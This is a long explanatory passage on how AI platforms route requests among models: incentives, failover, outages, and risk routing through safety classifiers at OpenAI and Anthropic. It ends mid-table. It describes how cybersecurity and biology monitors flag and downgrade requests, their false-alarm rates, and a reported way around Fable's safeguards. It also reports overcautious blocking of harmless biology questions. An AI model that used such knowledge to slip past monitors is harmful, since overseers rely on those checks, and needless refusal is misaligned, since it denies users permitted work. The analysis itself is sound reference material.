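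Many users hated GPT-5's model router. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reports that they resented losing control and missed their favourite older models. Some suspected that OpenAI was deliberately misleading them. OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o for paying users, fixed faults in the routing and raised usage limits.

OpenAI's GPT-5 router increased use of the expensive reasoning models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that reasoning-model use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. However, a Plus subscriber who had always picked a reasoning model by hand might have got less reasoning than before.

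On December 11, 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, a $5-a-month plan. After that, they got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. In the release note, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI presented this as a way "to maximize choice". That explanation is hard to accept because OpenAI also implied in the note that free users could already select Thinking manually.

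OpenAI said it removed the router for free and Go users because they preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might return for them once the technology improved. Plus and Pro subscribers kept it. The Decoder, summarizing a report in WIRED, gives two other possible reasons. A source familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning is also expensive, and free users bring in no subscription revenue to pay for it. After the change, ChatGPT no longer automatically transferred free users to a reasoning model when they showed signs of distress.

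These explanations are compatible. People who leave because an answer takes three minutes do prefer speed, but they may not know that the slower answer was more likely to be right. A router trained to keep them satisfied would learn to give them the fast answer. Neither OpenAI nor the press accounts compared how often free users got correct answers before and after the change. Before the router existed, fewer than 1% of free users' requests or sessions seem to have involved reasoning, so a manual button probably doesn't replace the router for most people.

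Paying users later got more control. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI let them turn automatic switching on or off in a settings menu, and TechRadar reported that such a setting was on by default. In August 2026, OpenAI gave Plus and Pro users a slider to set how much reasoning ChatGPT does for an answer. Free users moved to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button for harder questions, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT's latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026).

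ChatGPT now offers levels called Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, depending on the plan, and the user makes most of the decision that the router used to make. On the free and Go plans, OpenAI uses Luna for both ordinary answers and Think, so choosing Think adds reasoning but doesn't switch to a stronger model. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 plan to merge its fast and reasoning models into one.

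### Who profits from the choice

A platform's incentives depend on how it charges. At the earlier prices of 0.1 cents for the insurer's small model and 5 cents for its large one, the platform's profit per answer would be:

| Pricing | Small model answers | Large model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flat 2 cents per answer | 1.9 cents | Loss of 3 cents |
| Model's price plus 5% | 0.005 cents | 0.25 cents |
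| Model's price with no markup | 0 | 0 |

A platform that charges a flat price profits by sending even a hard question, such as the one about the knee, to the small model, while a platform that charges a percentage fee profits by sending even a simple question about opening hours to the large one. Neither platform's profit depends directly on whether the customer got a correct answer.

Cursor's old Auto mode charged a flat price per token. In July 2026, Gergely pointed out in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Cursor kept any savings from routing to cheaper models, although Auto still cost customers less than most models. The router launched that month charged the selected model's own rate in Balance and Intelligence modes, and according to a later Cursor help page, every Auto mode now does this. The change removes Cursor's incentive to pick cheap models but shifts the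 risk of an expensive choice to the customer. One user complained on Cursor's forum that Auto had moved to Balance mode without a warning in the editor and had started charging for top models.

Subscriptions create the same conflict as flat prices, because the customer pays the same each month whichever model answers. ChatGPT and Perplexity both face this conflict, though Perplexity's documentation doesn't show that it chooses cheaper models for this reason. OpenAI's router raised the company's costs by sending more requests to reasoning models, and it lasted four months for the users who paid least.

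A company that develops models has another reason to favour some models over others. ChatGPT's router never considered a competitor's model, even when one might have answered better. Perplexity's pool includes Sonar, its own adaptation of a Llama model. Cursor develops a coding model called Composer, and its router requires customers to allow Grok 4.5 as well, although the company describes "model neutrality" as core to how its product works. Cursor says the router needs a capable but inexpensive model to save money, which is reasonable but doesn't explain why a different inexpensive model couldn't fill the role.

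Ramp answers this concern by saying, "We don't build models, so we have no reason to favor any particular one." Ramp therefore has no models of its own to favour, but commercial deals with vendors could still give it a reason to prefer some models. In the same announcement, Ramp offered 50% off one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, until September 18. Ramp's routing is free through the end of 2026, so its longer-term incentives will depend on what it charges after that.

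OpenRouter promised that its commitment to treating models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company." Its new owner, Stripe, may reduce the pressure to profit from routing. Semafor argues that Stripe can accept low margins on routing because it can earn money from related services such as billing, tax and fraud prevention. But Stripe says its customers include the vast majority of companies developing and building with AI, so OpenRouter may now be choosing among its parent company's clients. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* (2026) adds that Stripe could see which models customers use, for what work and at what cost, and how much revenue that use brings in.

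These incentives are a reason to check a platform's choices, but they don't prove that those choices are bad. The insurer can log the model named in each reply, draw a random sample of coverage questions and also send them to its best fixed model. If the fixed model answers noticeably more of them correctly, the insurer should stop using the automatic mode for coverage questions, whatever the reason for the router's choices. Cursor's customers can run the same test only if an administrator has made the model visible.

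## Switching when a model, host or vendor fails

When the model a router has chosen doesn't respond, the gateway has to detect the failure, decide whether to retry, and find a substitute, usually while a customer is waiting.

### From a failed call to a working one

The gateway uses *health checks* to detect which hosts are working before it sends them anything important. It can send each host a small test question every minute, or monitor whether real requests succeed. OpenRouter monitors real requests, which works because it has so much traffic. The insurer's chatbot may get no requests for an hour at night, so its gateway also needs test questions.

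A *timeout* is the longest the gateway will wait for a reply. It is hard to set because response times vary widely. *How to Evaluate LLM Provider Performance Across Latency, Throughput, and Uptime* gives figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one day in June 2026. On Amazon's Bedrock the median response time was 6.3 seconds, but one request in a hundred took more than 77.4 seconds. On Google's Vertex the figures were 7.8 and 92.1 seconds. A 30-second timeout would cut off some calls that would have succeeded, while a 90-second timeout would keep a customer waiting that long when a server had failed.

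Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes a gateway that starts a second call if the first hasn't answered after a set delay, then uses whichever finishes first. The slower call may still cost money. OpenRouter warns that some hosts, including Bedrock and Google, keep generating and billing after a customer cancels.

Many faults are brief, so the gateway usually retries before switching to another host. It should wait longer after each failed attempt, for example one second, then two, then four, and vary the waits at random so that thousands of clients don't retry at the same time. Some error replies from OpenRouter include the number of seconds to wait.

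Careless retries can prolong an outage. If the application, the gateway and the host's software each make three attempts, one request can become 27 calls to an already overloaded server. On February 4, an OpenAI database lost some capacity during maintenance, and unexpected internal retries added to the load. Some ChatGPT users got errors for 53 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

A *circuit breaker* stops the gateway from calling a failing service. If at least 40% of Salesforce's OpenAI traffic fails within 60 seconds, its gateway sends everything to the same model on Microsoft's Azure, and switches back after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. The long pause keeps traffic from bouncing back and forth during a partial recovery. A two-minute fault can therefore keep customers on the backup for 20 minutes, but this matters little when the backup is the same model. The insurer shouldn't copy the 40%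 rule without adding a minimum number of requests, because at one request a minute a single failure would trip the breaker.

Then the gateway needs an order of fallbacks. LiteLLM, a gateway that businesses can run themselves, retries the request first and then moves to another group of models. The example in LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* backs up one OpenAI model with another, but both run on Azure, so a wide enough Azure fault would stop both. The insurer could try the same model on another host, then a tested model from a different vendor, and finally tell the customer that a colleague will call back. It would start with the same model because it already knows how that model handles the prompts.

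### Half-finished answers and interrupted agents

Most chatbots display an answer as the model writes it. If the connection drops partway through, a customer may be left with text that looks like a complete answer but is wrong. For example, she might see only "Yes, your policy covers up to 20 sessions" when the rest of the sentence was "unless the injury predates your policy".

If a host fails before the first words of a reply reach the application, OpenRouter can switch to another host unnoticed. After that, it reports the error inside the reply instead of switching. The status code still indicates success, because OpenRouter sends it as soon as a host accepts the request. The insurer's software therefore has to check the reply for an error and for the marker that shows why the model stopped.

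It can then discard the fragment and start again, or ask a model to continue from it. For the second approach, Atlassian suggests a prompt containing the original instruction and the interrupted text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically either continues the text or explains that it already fulfils the instruction. Adding such an explanation to half an answer about insurance cover would make things worse. For coverage questions, the insurer would do better to hold the answer back until it is complete, which makes the customer wait but leaves time to fail over and check the result.

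Switching is harder with agents, because they act as well as write. Suppose an agent books a physiotherapy appointment and the vendor fails before the agent records the booking. If a second model restarts the job, it may book another appointment. To prevent this, the insurer has to save the result of each step outside the model and give each booking a unique number, so that the clinic's system can ignore a repeated request. The new model also needs enough of the conversation to continue. Salesforce monitors its failovers partly to decide how many turns to pass along.

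### How OpenRouter picks a host

OpenRouter formerly chose among hosts of the same model mainly by price. It moved any host with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue and weighted the rest by $1/\text{price}^2$. With healthy hosts at $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens, the weights were 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so the cheapest host got about 73% of requests.

OpenRouter now estimates the cost of a good response at each host. It considers output speed, the wait for the first token, how often the host rejects requests because it lacks capacity, how often it fails, and whether its tool calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate other software) are well formed.

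It also replaces the list price with an *effective price*, which reflects how often a host reuses earlier work on the same text. Suppose one host charges $1.00 per million prompt tokens and reuses nothing. Another charges $1.20 but has half the tokens in its cache and bills those at a tenth of the price. The second host's effective price is 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.12 = $0.66 per million. Because the insurer repeatedly sends the same pages of policy terms, the second host is cheaper for it despite the higher list price.

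OpenRouter picks a host by a weighted random draw that sends most of the traffic to hosts close to the best. Hosts far behind still get a few requests so that OpenRouter can detect whether they improve, but a host with a far worse error rate than the others gets none until it recovers. After a failure, OpenRouter draws again from the remaining hosts. Follow-up questions go to the same host while it has the conversation in its cache.

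Customers who set their own order of hosts or sort by price bypass all of the default's measures. None of these measures tests whether an answer is right. The check on tool calls comes closest, but a well-formed call can still book the wrong clinic.

### The availability sum

Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the shares of time that two vendors are down, and $g$ the share of time that a fault in the gateway or a common cloud stops both. If these failures are independent,

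$$\text{availability} = (1-g)\,(1-u_1u_2)$$

Two vendors that are each up 99.5% of the time have a combined availability of 1 − 0.005² = 99.9975% if nothing else can fail. A shared fault that occurs 0.1% of the time lowers that to just under 99.9%.

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two vendors, independent failures | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
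| Two vendors, the second down during 5% of the first's outages | 99.975% | 2.2 hours |
| Two independent vendors plus a 0.1% shared fault | 99.8975% | 9 hours |
| Three independent vendors plus a 0.1% shared fault | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |

With the shared fault, a third vendor saves 13 minutes a year. Halving the shared fault would save more than four hours.

A shared fault rate of 0.1% is realistic for a gateway. OpenRouter (2026) reports two outages in one week of February, both after its cache failed and all requests went to the database at once. On February 17, between 80% and 90% of requests failed for 25 minutes, and on February 19 nearly all failed for 29 minutes. The two outages total 54 minutes, slightly more than a year's allowed downtime at 99.99% availability, the figure Salesforce advertises for Agentforce. Pingoru's *OpenRouter Outage History*, a copy of OpenRouter's status records,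 lists another 7 hours 13 minutes of outages since mid-April, or between 0.1% and 0.2% of the time. Some of these affected only one service, such as video generation.

The February outages also produced 401 errors, which normally mean that the customer's key is invalid. An application that treats every 401 as an invalid key won't switch. Salesforce's gateway does switch on 401 errors, and the February outages are a good reason to do so.

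A gateway can also fail when the infrastructure it runs on fails. Vercel's AI Gateway had elevated error rates for more than four hours on February 11, 2026, after a fault in the company's servers in two regions, according to Pingoru's *Elevated Error Rate on AI Gateway in cle1 and fra1* (2026). Requests from other regions could also fail if the gateway routed them through those two.

The insurer can keep the chatbot running during a gateway outage by letting it call one vendor directly. But the gateway also applies the rules on medical data and keeps the log, so the direct route needs to do both as well, or the chatbot will run without those safeguards until the gateway is back.

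### Outages on record

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) collected outage reports for 30 AI, cloud and software providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Wu counted 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours in developer services at 17 model vendors.

| Vendor | Disruptions | Total hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 hours |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 hours |

Each total is between 5% and 6% of the period, about ten times the downtime assumed in the calculation above, but the two figures measure different things. A disruption in Wu's registry may slow or stop only one product while most requests still succeed, and hours count twice when two incidents overlap. But Wu's count leaves out disruptions shorter than an hour. An insurer that wants the failure rate for its own requests has to get it from its gateway log.

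Vendors gave no root cause in 95% of the status reports. Among the disruptions with a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud provider that the vendor depended on, 20% from a new release or changed settings, and 19% from overload. Vendors that rent from the same cloud provider can therefore fail at the same time.

One vendor's outage might also overload another if enough customers switch at once. Wu's totals are weak evidence that this doesn't happen regularly. Disruptions at the 17 vendors add up to 2,587 hours, and even in a slightly shorter window they cover 2,215 separate hours, so most of them don't seem to have coincided. Brief slowdowns or an occasional chain of failures are still possible. A better test would be to check whether overload at one vendor becomes more common in the hour after another goes down, but this is hard while so few reports give a cause.

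Many customers may not switch at all. Wu also studied people who run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In hours when OpenAI's services were disrupted, these operators released about a third fewer new programs than usual (95% confidence interval: 6% to 52%). Programs already running kept trading normally. If most of these operators had moved to another vendor within minutes, the drop should have been much smaller.

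### Losing a model while its servers still work

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model for general use, in June 2026, and GitHub added it to Copilot on June 9 (GitHub, 2026). Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

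In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the Commerce Department had used export controls. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to disable both models for everyone. Officials told the company they had acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results.

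Switching hosts didn't help. Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. GitHub withdrew Fable from Copilot the same day. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working, so a customer with a fallback to another model could keep operating.

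The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026, for Deutsche Welle) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) adds that Anthropic will let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

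The suspension lasted about 18 days, or 5% of a year, so Fable's availability for 2026 would look poor even if its servers had never failed. A second American vendor gives only partial protection against this kind of suspension. According to Sobhan, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in the same month, also at the government's request. An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers is safer in this respect because no vendor can switch it off, although a government could still forbid its use.

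A ban can also apply to only some customers. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. If the insurer had such a contract, a fallback from Fable to Opus would have been useless for that work.

Changes in price or policy can have the same effect as an outage. OpenRouter lets customers set a maximum price, and a request fails if every host charges more. Fable came with a new data policy under which Anthropic keeps Fable's prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse, whereas GitHub's other Claude models operated without retention. An insurer that allows no retention of medical questions could not have used Fable as a fallback.

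### What changes when a different host or model answers

Even switching between hosts of the same model can change the answer, because some hosts run the model at lower precision to save memory. A model with 31 billion parameters takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. A single host may sell several versions, as DeepInfra does with Gemma 4 31B.

Hosts also differ in which settings they support. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a host that ignores some of the request's settings, although it prefers hosts that support tools and structured output when the request needs them. Its default data setting also permits hosts that store prompts and may train on them. Before the insurer relies on automatic failover, it should require support for every setting, restrict the precision and exclude hosts that collect data, although each restriction leaves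 fewer hosts to fail over to.

Hosts can differ in speed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median response time was 24% longer on Vertex than on Bedrock. A handful of test questions would show that both hosts are running, but measuring a difference in accuracy takes many more. If one host gets 90% of coverage questions right and another 85%, the insurer needs to ask each about 700 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

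Switching to another model changes more. The new model may refuse a question about painkillers after surgery that the old one answered, or answer one that the old one refused. It may give less weight to the instruction to rely only on the policy terms, or fill in a booking form differently. The insurer has probably spent months adjusting its prompts to the usual model, and the fallback gets the same prompts untested. Some gateways also treat a safety refusal as an error and send the request to another model, but refusals should have their own routing rules.

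This matters more the longer the fallback is in use. Suppose the insurer gets 100 coverage questions a day, and its usual model is right 92% of the time and the fallback 80%. If the usual model is down 0.5% of the time, the fallback answers about 180 questions a year and adds about 22 wrong answers. An 18-day suspension adds 216. During a brief outage, the insurer can promise to call customers back, which is a minor inconvenience and avoids the extra errors. During an 18-day suspension, employees would have to handle 1,800 questions, so the insurer needs a fallback that it has tested as thoroughly as the model it replaces.

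That test has to reach the fallback. LiteLLM had flags that simulated a failure, but since version 1.85.0 its proxy removes them from incoming requests. A test that still uses them gets a normal answer from the usual model and appears to pass. The insurer should block the usual model, confirm from the reply which model answered, and score the answers.

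## Sending risky requests to a different model

A gateway sometimes has reason to send a request to a different model even when the usual one is working normally. Some requests are risky because a bad answer could seriously hurt the person asking, or because a good answer could help someone hurt other people. Risk routing requires a way to recognize these requests and a rule for weighing the possible harms against cost.

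### Adding harm to the calculation

The routing rules described earlier weigh the chance of a right answer against the price of the call. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, add the damage that failures do. Their measure, risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, is the value that a system delivers minus everything it costs. In dollars per request,

$$\text{RADE} = U - \Big(C_{\text{infer}} + C_{\text{retry}} + C_{\text{review}} + \sum_{k} p_k L_k\Big)$$

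where $U$ is the value of the correct answers and the three $C$ terms are the costs of running the models, retrying and having people review answers. For each kind of failure $k$, $p_k$ is its probability and $L_k$ is the damage it does. A wrong answer therefore counts twice, once because the customer misses the value of a right one and once for the damage.

Abbas and colleagues compare two systems in a case where a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one does no damage:

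| System | Right answers | Cost per request | Net value | Value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 20% | $0.01 | $0.19 | 20 |
| Expensive | 90% | $0.10 | $0.80 | 9 |

Dividing value by cost makes the cheap system look more than twice as good, even though it fails on four out of five requests. Subtracting cost from value gives the ranking an operator would want.

The damage term can change which model the health insurer should use for the question about the second knee operation. When a right answer was worth 20 cents and errors did no damage, the medium model beat the large one by a cent. If each wrong answer also does 7 cents of damage, the large model wins. With enough damage, the best choice is a person. Suppose a right answer is worth $5 to the customer, and an employee costs $4 per question and is right 99% of the time. The net values are then:

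| Average damage per wrong answer | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.50 | $3.74 | $4.45 | $0.95 |
| $20 | −$7.50 | −$1.26 | $2.45 | $0.75 |
| $50 | −$22.50 | −$8.76 | −$0.55 | $0.45 |

An average of $50 per wrong answer is plausible, since only one in 40 would have to leave a customer with a $2,000 bill. But the customer pays that bill, so an insurer that counted only its own losses could put the damage close to zero. Abbas and colleagues want $L_k$ to cover the damage to everyone affected. Money that merely changes hands, such as a claim the insurer pays by mistake, shouldn't count at face value.

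For severe harms, such as dangerous medical advice, the operator sets a maximum probability instead of a price. It rules out any system that exceeds the limit, however high its net value, and picks the best of the remaining systems. The limits must hold for each group of users, and for low-revenue requests as well as high-revenue ones.

A limit like this is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, the insurer would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none that were dangerous.

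The operator also benefits from low damage figures and loose limits, so Abbas and colleagues argue that it shouldn't set them alone and should at least publish them with its reasons. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. For a router, it amounts to an argument for combining risk routing with a cascade, so that the system can still escalate a request based on the first model's answer.

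### A more careful model or a weaker one

The right model for a risky request depends on whether a bad answer or a capable one would do more harm. If a customer whose claim the insurer has refused tells its chatbot that she can't go on living with the pain, her message should go to whichever model handles such conversations best, and probably to a person as well. Another user might ask the same chatbot to write software for breaking into a hospital's patient records. If the chatbot doesn't refuse, that request should go to a model too weak at hacking to be much help.

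A router has to identify the kind of risk as well as the amount. If it gave each message only a risk score, it would send both messages to the same place, which would be wrong for one of them.

The harm from a false alarm also differs. A customer who was only exaggerating her pain gets a more cautious reply than she wanted, perhaps after a longer wait. A security engineer whom the router misclassifies as an attacker loses access to the model's full ability, which may be what the engineer is paying for.

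### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI used the first kind of routing in ChatGPT. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

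Users discovered the system before OpenAI explained how it worked. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation, dates the discovery to September 27, when data from ChatGPT showed some prompts going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI was testing a safety router (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said it switched models temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

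Many paying customers were angry. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One complained that the menu for choosing a model had become "basically UI theater." The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had announced the system for acute distress, but Turley described it as covering "sensitive and emotional topics" in general. A user's tests suggested that harmless personal messages, and even questions about ChatGPT's own persona, could trigger it. Some critics found this patronizing and thought OpenAI was confusing protecting children with restricting everyone.

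Turley's reply addressed how long a switch lasted but not false alarms or the lack of an opt-out. Naming the model on request does little for people who don't know it has changed. The case against an opt-out is stronger, because the people most at risk might be the ones who opt out.

OpenAI later added the words "Used GPT-5" under some replies to show that the router had sent the message to a different model. A user quotes OpenAI's explanation of this notice in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

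OpenAI also changed which model received these conversations. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, on October 3 and found that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. From then on, sensitive messages from people using automatic selection or a non-reasoning model went to Instant, which answered sooner.

### What the 65 to 80% figure measures

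Later that month OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's undesired responses in mental-health conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%. It is tempting to credit the router, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes the fall to the October 3 update of the default model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) breaks the estimates down by topic, comparing them with the version of GPT-5 from August 15:

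| Topic | Estimated fall in undesired responses | Desired responses on hard test cases, old GPT-5 | New GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 50% | 97% |

The hard test cases compare one model with another, so they don't measure the effect of routing. For suicide and self-harm, the drop estimated from live use reflects both the new model and "additional safeguards". Routing may have contributed to that drop, but nobody can separate its share.

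Other results from OpenAI suggest roughly how much switching models could help. Clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses in difficult conversations than GPT-4o, the older model that many of the angry subscribers preferred. If the router had moved every such conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5, it might have achieved a similar reduction. If it had recognized only half of them, the reduction would have been about 20% to 26%. These estimates are uncertain because the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of judgments.

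### Distress routing since then

The original conflict has partly gone away because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It is unclear whether the distress router still runs. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes improvements to the model's training and a new system of *safety summaries*, but does not mention switching models.

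A safety summary is a short, temporary note about something worrying in an earlier conversation. ChatGPT uses it only when a serious safety concern arises. The summaries provide context that any router would lack if it saw only the current conversation. For example, a question about how many painkillers a pharmacy will sell at once looks ordinary without the context of what the same person wrote the day before. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the changes improved safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI designed these tests around difficult cases, so they don't measure performance in typical use.

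ChatGPT can also connect a user in crisis with someone they have chosen, through Trusted Contact, an optional feature OpenAI launched in May. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may find it hard to set up. Some routing depends on the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), users the company identifies as under 18 get a more protected version of ChatGPT, as do adults whose age it can't estimate with confidence, until they verify it.

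An insurer that wants to send distressed customers to a more careful model can't assume that a recent one is careful enough. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on a test by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with suicidal, psychotic or manic users. Leading models encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions less often than earlier ones, but most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent.

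### Suspected hacking requests to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether a prompt or response concerns cybersecurity. If so, a slower reasoning model sorts it into categories. Low-risk material could serve education or ordinary security work. High-risk *dual-use* material, such as complex exploitation techniques, could help both defenders and attackers. The last category is directly harmful action, such as stealing data. OpenAI uses the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to identify accounts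 that need closer investigation.

OpenAI tested the second stage on deliberately hard examples, including borderline cases and some that an earlier version had missed:

| What the monitor judged | Risky items that it flagged | Flagged items that were risky |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

On these examples, about 63% of the flagged prompts and 76% of the flagged responses were false alarms. Live traffic contains easier cases, so these rates don't predict how often the monitor is wrong in use. OpenAI said it had accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests.

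The system card doesn't name the less capable model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion thread, a subscriber says the coding assistant suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had answered. At that point OpenAI was still planning to tell users about such switches. Its plan, quoted by a forum user in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, was to add notices to all its Codex products, with a link for applying for full access.

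That application matters because defenders and attackers often make the same request. "Find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from the programmer who will fix them or from someone who has stolen the code. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards may affect legitimate security work. It offers wider access to people and companies that verify their identity, which gives OpenAI information that isn't in the request.

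OpenAI has since moved away from automatic switching. Its guidance for GPT-5.6 describes an extra safety check that delays the answer. During the check, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. After a burst of suspicious requests, the checks can temporarily apply to all requests from that account, including those unrelated to security or biology.

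Applications that call OpenAI's specialized security models directly get an error instead. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer can temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the customer doesn't attach a separate identifier to each of its users, one user's activity can cut off the whole organization. The error has its own code, `cyber_policy`, so a gateway can tell it from an outage.

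### Fallbacks from Claude Fable

Anthropic still switches models automatically, and by now it does so openly. Its Fable models run classifiers on every request. The table combines Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and shows which model takes over:

| Type of request | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
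|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology and toxicology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Certain tasks in developing frontier LLMs | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic chooses the substitute according to what each model can do. Opus 5 takes over biology requests because it is weaker than Fable at long research projects that could lead to serious risks. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 is capable enough to need its own fallback, so those requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic will need to change these fallbacks regularly as its models improve. Opus 5.5, for example, is better at biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic had to give it safeguards similar to Fable's. A vendor that stops offering its older models will eventually have no model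 weak enough to use as a fallback.

In the Claude apps, switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, whereas OpenAI's distress router changed models one message at a time. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses when a request is blocked.

The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. If the insurer's chatbot retrieved a toxicology report from a customer's file, the report could trigger a fallback even though she had asked only about her physiotherapy.

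For businesses that call Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API), however, switching is off until the developer sets it up. An insurer that overlooked this might show its customer an empty reply when a classifier blocks a request.

Billing depends on the category and on when the block happens. When a classifier blocks a Fable request before any output, Anthropic charges for the request if the category is biology, LLM development or reasoning extraction, but not if it is cybersecurity. Anthropic says the charge discourages coordinated attacks on the safeguards and applies to the categories with the fewest false alarms. If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the prompt and the text produced so far. The customer also pays for the substitute model's answer at that model's own rate, less a credit because the substitute can't reuse the stored work on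 the conversation. A false alarm in biology can therefore mean paying for two calls and getting the weaker model's answer.

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions to Fable 5, including many harmless ones, because it judged that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained it. The new version, released in August, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

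Questions about symptoms and lab results now mostly stay with Fable, which matters to a health insurer. Requests for professional research in areas such as virology and drug design still go to a different model, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for that work. The 85% figure measures only how often the model switches. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the classifier now misses more of them.

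The update reached Anthropic's own services before it reached Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so for a time the choice of host affected which biology questions were sent to the fallback model.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are dangerous. It detects 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

| | Dangerous requests | Harmless requests |
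|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

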